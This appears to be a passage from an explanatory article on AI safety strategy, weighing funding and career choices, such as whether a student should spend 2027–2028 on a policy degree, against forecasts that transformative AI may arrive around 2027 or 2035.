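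Forethought recommends that funders focus on timelines closer to 2035. It doubts that organisations could use tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, because they would have to find and train staff. With a slower takeoff, funders might also pay for human-level AI researchers, whom they could add almost without limit. Donations are already growing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists funders that expected to give roughly $1.8 billion in total in 2026, about three times their 2025 total, with more than half of it coming from Coefficient Giving.

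*We need unhobbled donors*, another 2026 post, argues that donors should hurry because new organisations need years to earn the trust of officials and the press, and money may be of little use by 2028 or 2029. The two positions are partly compatible, since a donor can pay now to start organisations that will be able to use much larger sums in 2035. They conflict over money that a donor could either invest or give to existing groups.

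The choice between working now and training first is sharpest for students. In *Timelines to what?*, on Coefficient Giving's blog, tlevin (2026) imagines someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would then make them 40% more effective until 2036. He starts with Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will be made, and adjusts it for leverage. He guesses that work before 2029 does three times as much good as work between 2029 and 2036, and that work after 2036 does a third as much.

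| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

Without the adjustment, the student gives up 15 points of impact by studying and gains 18 (40% of the 45 points between 2029 and 2036), so the degree is worthwhile. With the adjustment, the student gives up 44 points and gains only 17. The multiplier of three comes from a survey about a slightly different question, and tlevin says it may be totally wrong. But even with a much smaller multiplier, the student would do better to start work than to study, provided leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as high as in the following eight years.

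Ord thinks the AI safety community may already lean too far towards short timelines. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

### What the November forecasts change

Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That milestone is close to Forethought's full automation of AI research, so anyone who trusts the forecast should give the 2027 scenario a much higher probability. The formula stays the same, because it gives the benefit of work on each timeline before we multiply that benefit by the timeline's probability.

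Suppose a researcher could lower takeover risk by 1.2 percentage points in 2027 or by 1 point in 2035. With Taylor's totals, the benefits are 1.2 × 0.21 = 0.25 and 1 × 0.27 = 0.27, so preparing for 2035 is slightly better if both dates are equally likely. If the researcher concludes from the forecasts that 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, the 2027 benefit doubles to 0.50 relative to 0.27 for 2035, and preparing for 2027 is clearly better.

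However, the end of 2027 is now only about a year away, down from almost two when Forethought published its estimates. If that halves what the researcher could achieve by then, the comparison is again 0.25 against 0.27, and the higher probability only offsets the lost time. People who can be useful within weeks lose less, so they have the strongest reason to change their plans in response to the forecasts.

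Slow projects lose expected value as transformative AI becomes more likely to arrive before they have an effect. In March, Ord thought a book would need about five years to have a real impact and put the chance that transformative AI would arrive first at 20%, so the book kept 80% of its expected value. For someone who now puts that chance at 60%, it would keep only 40%. The November forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so people who expect governments to impose one have reason to discount slow projects less.
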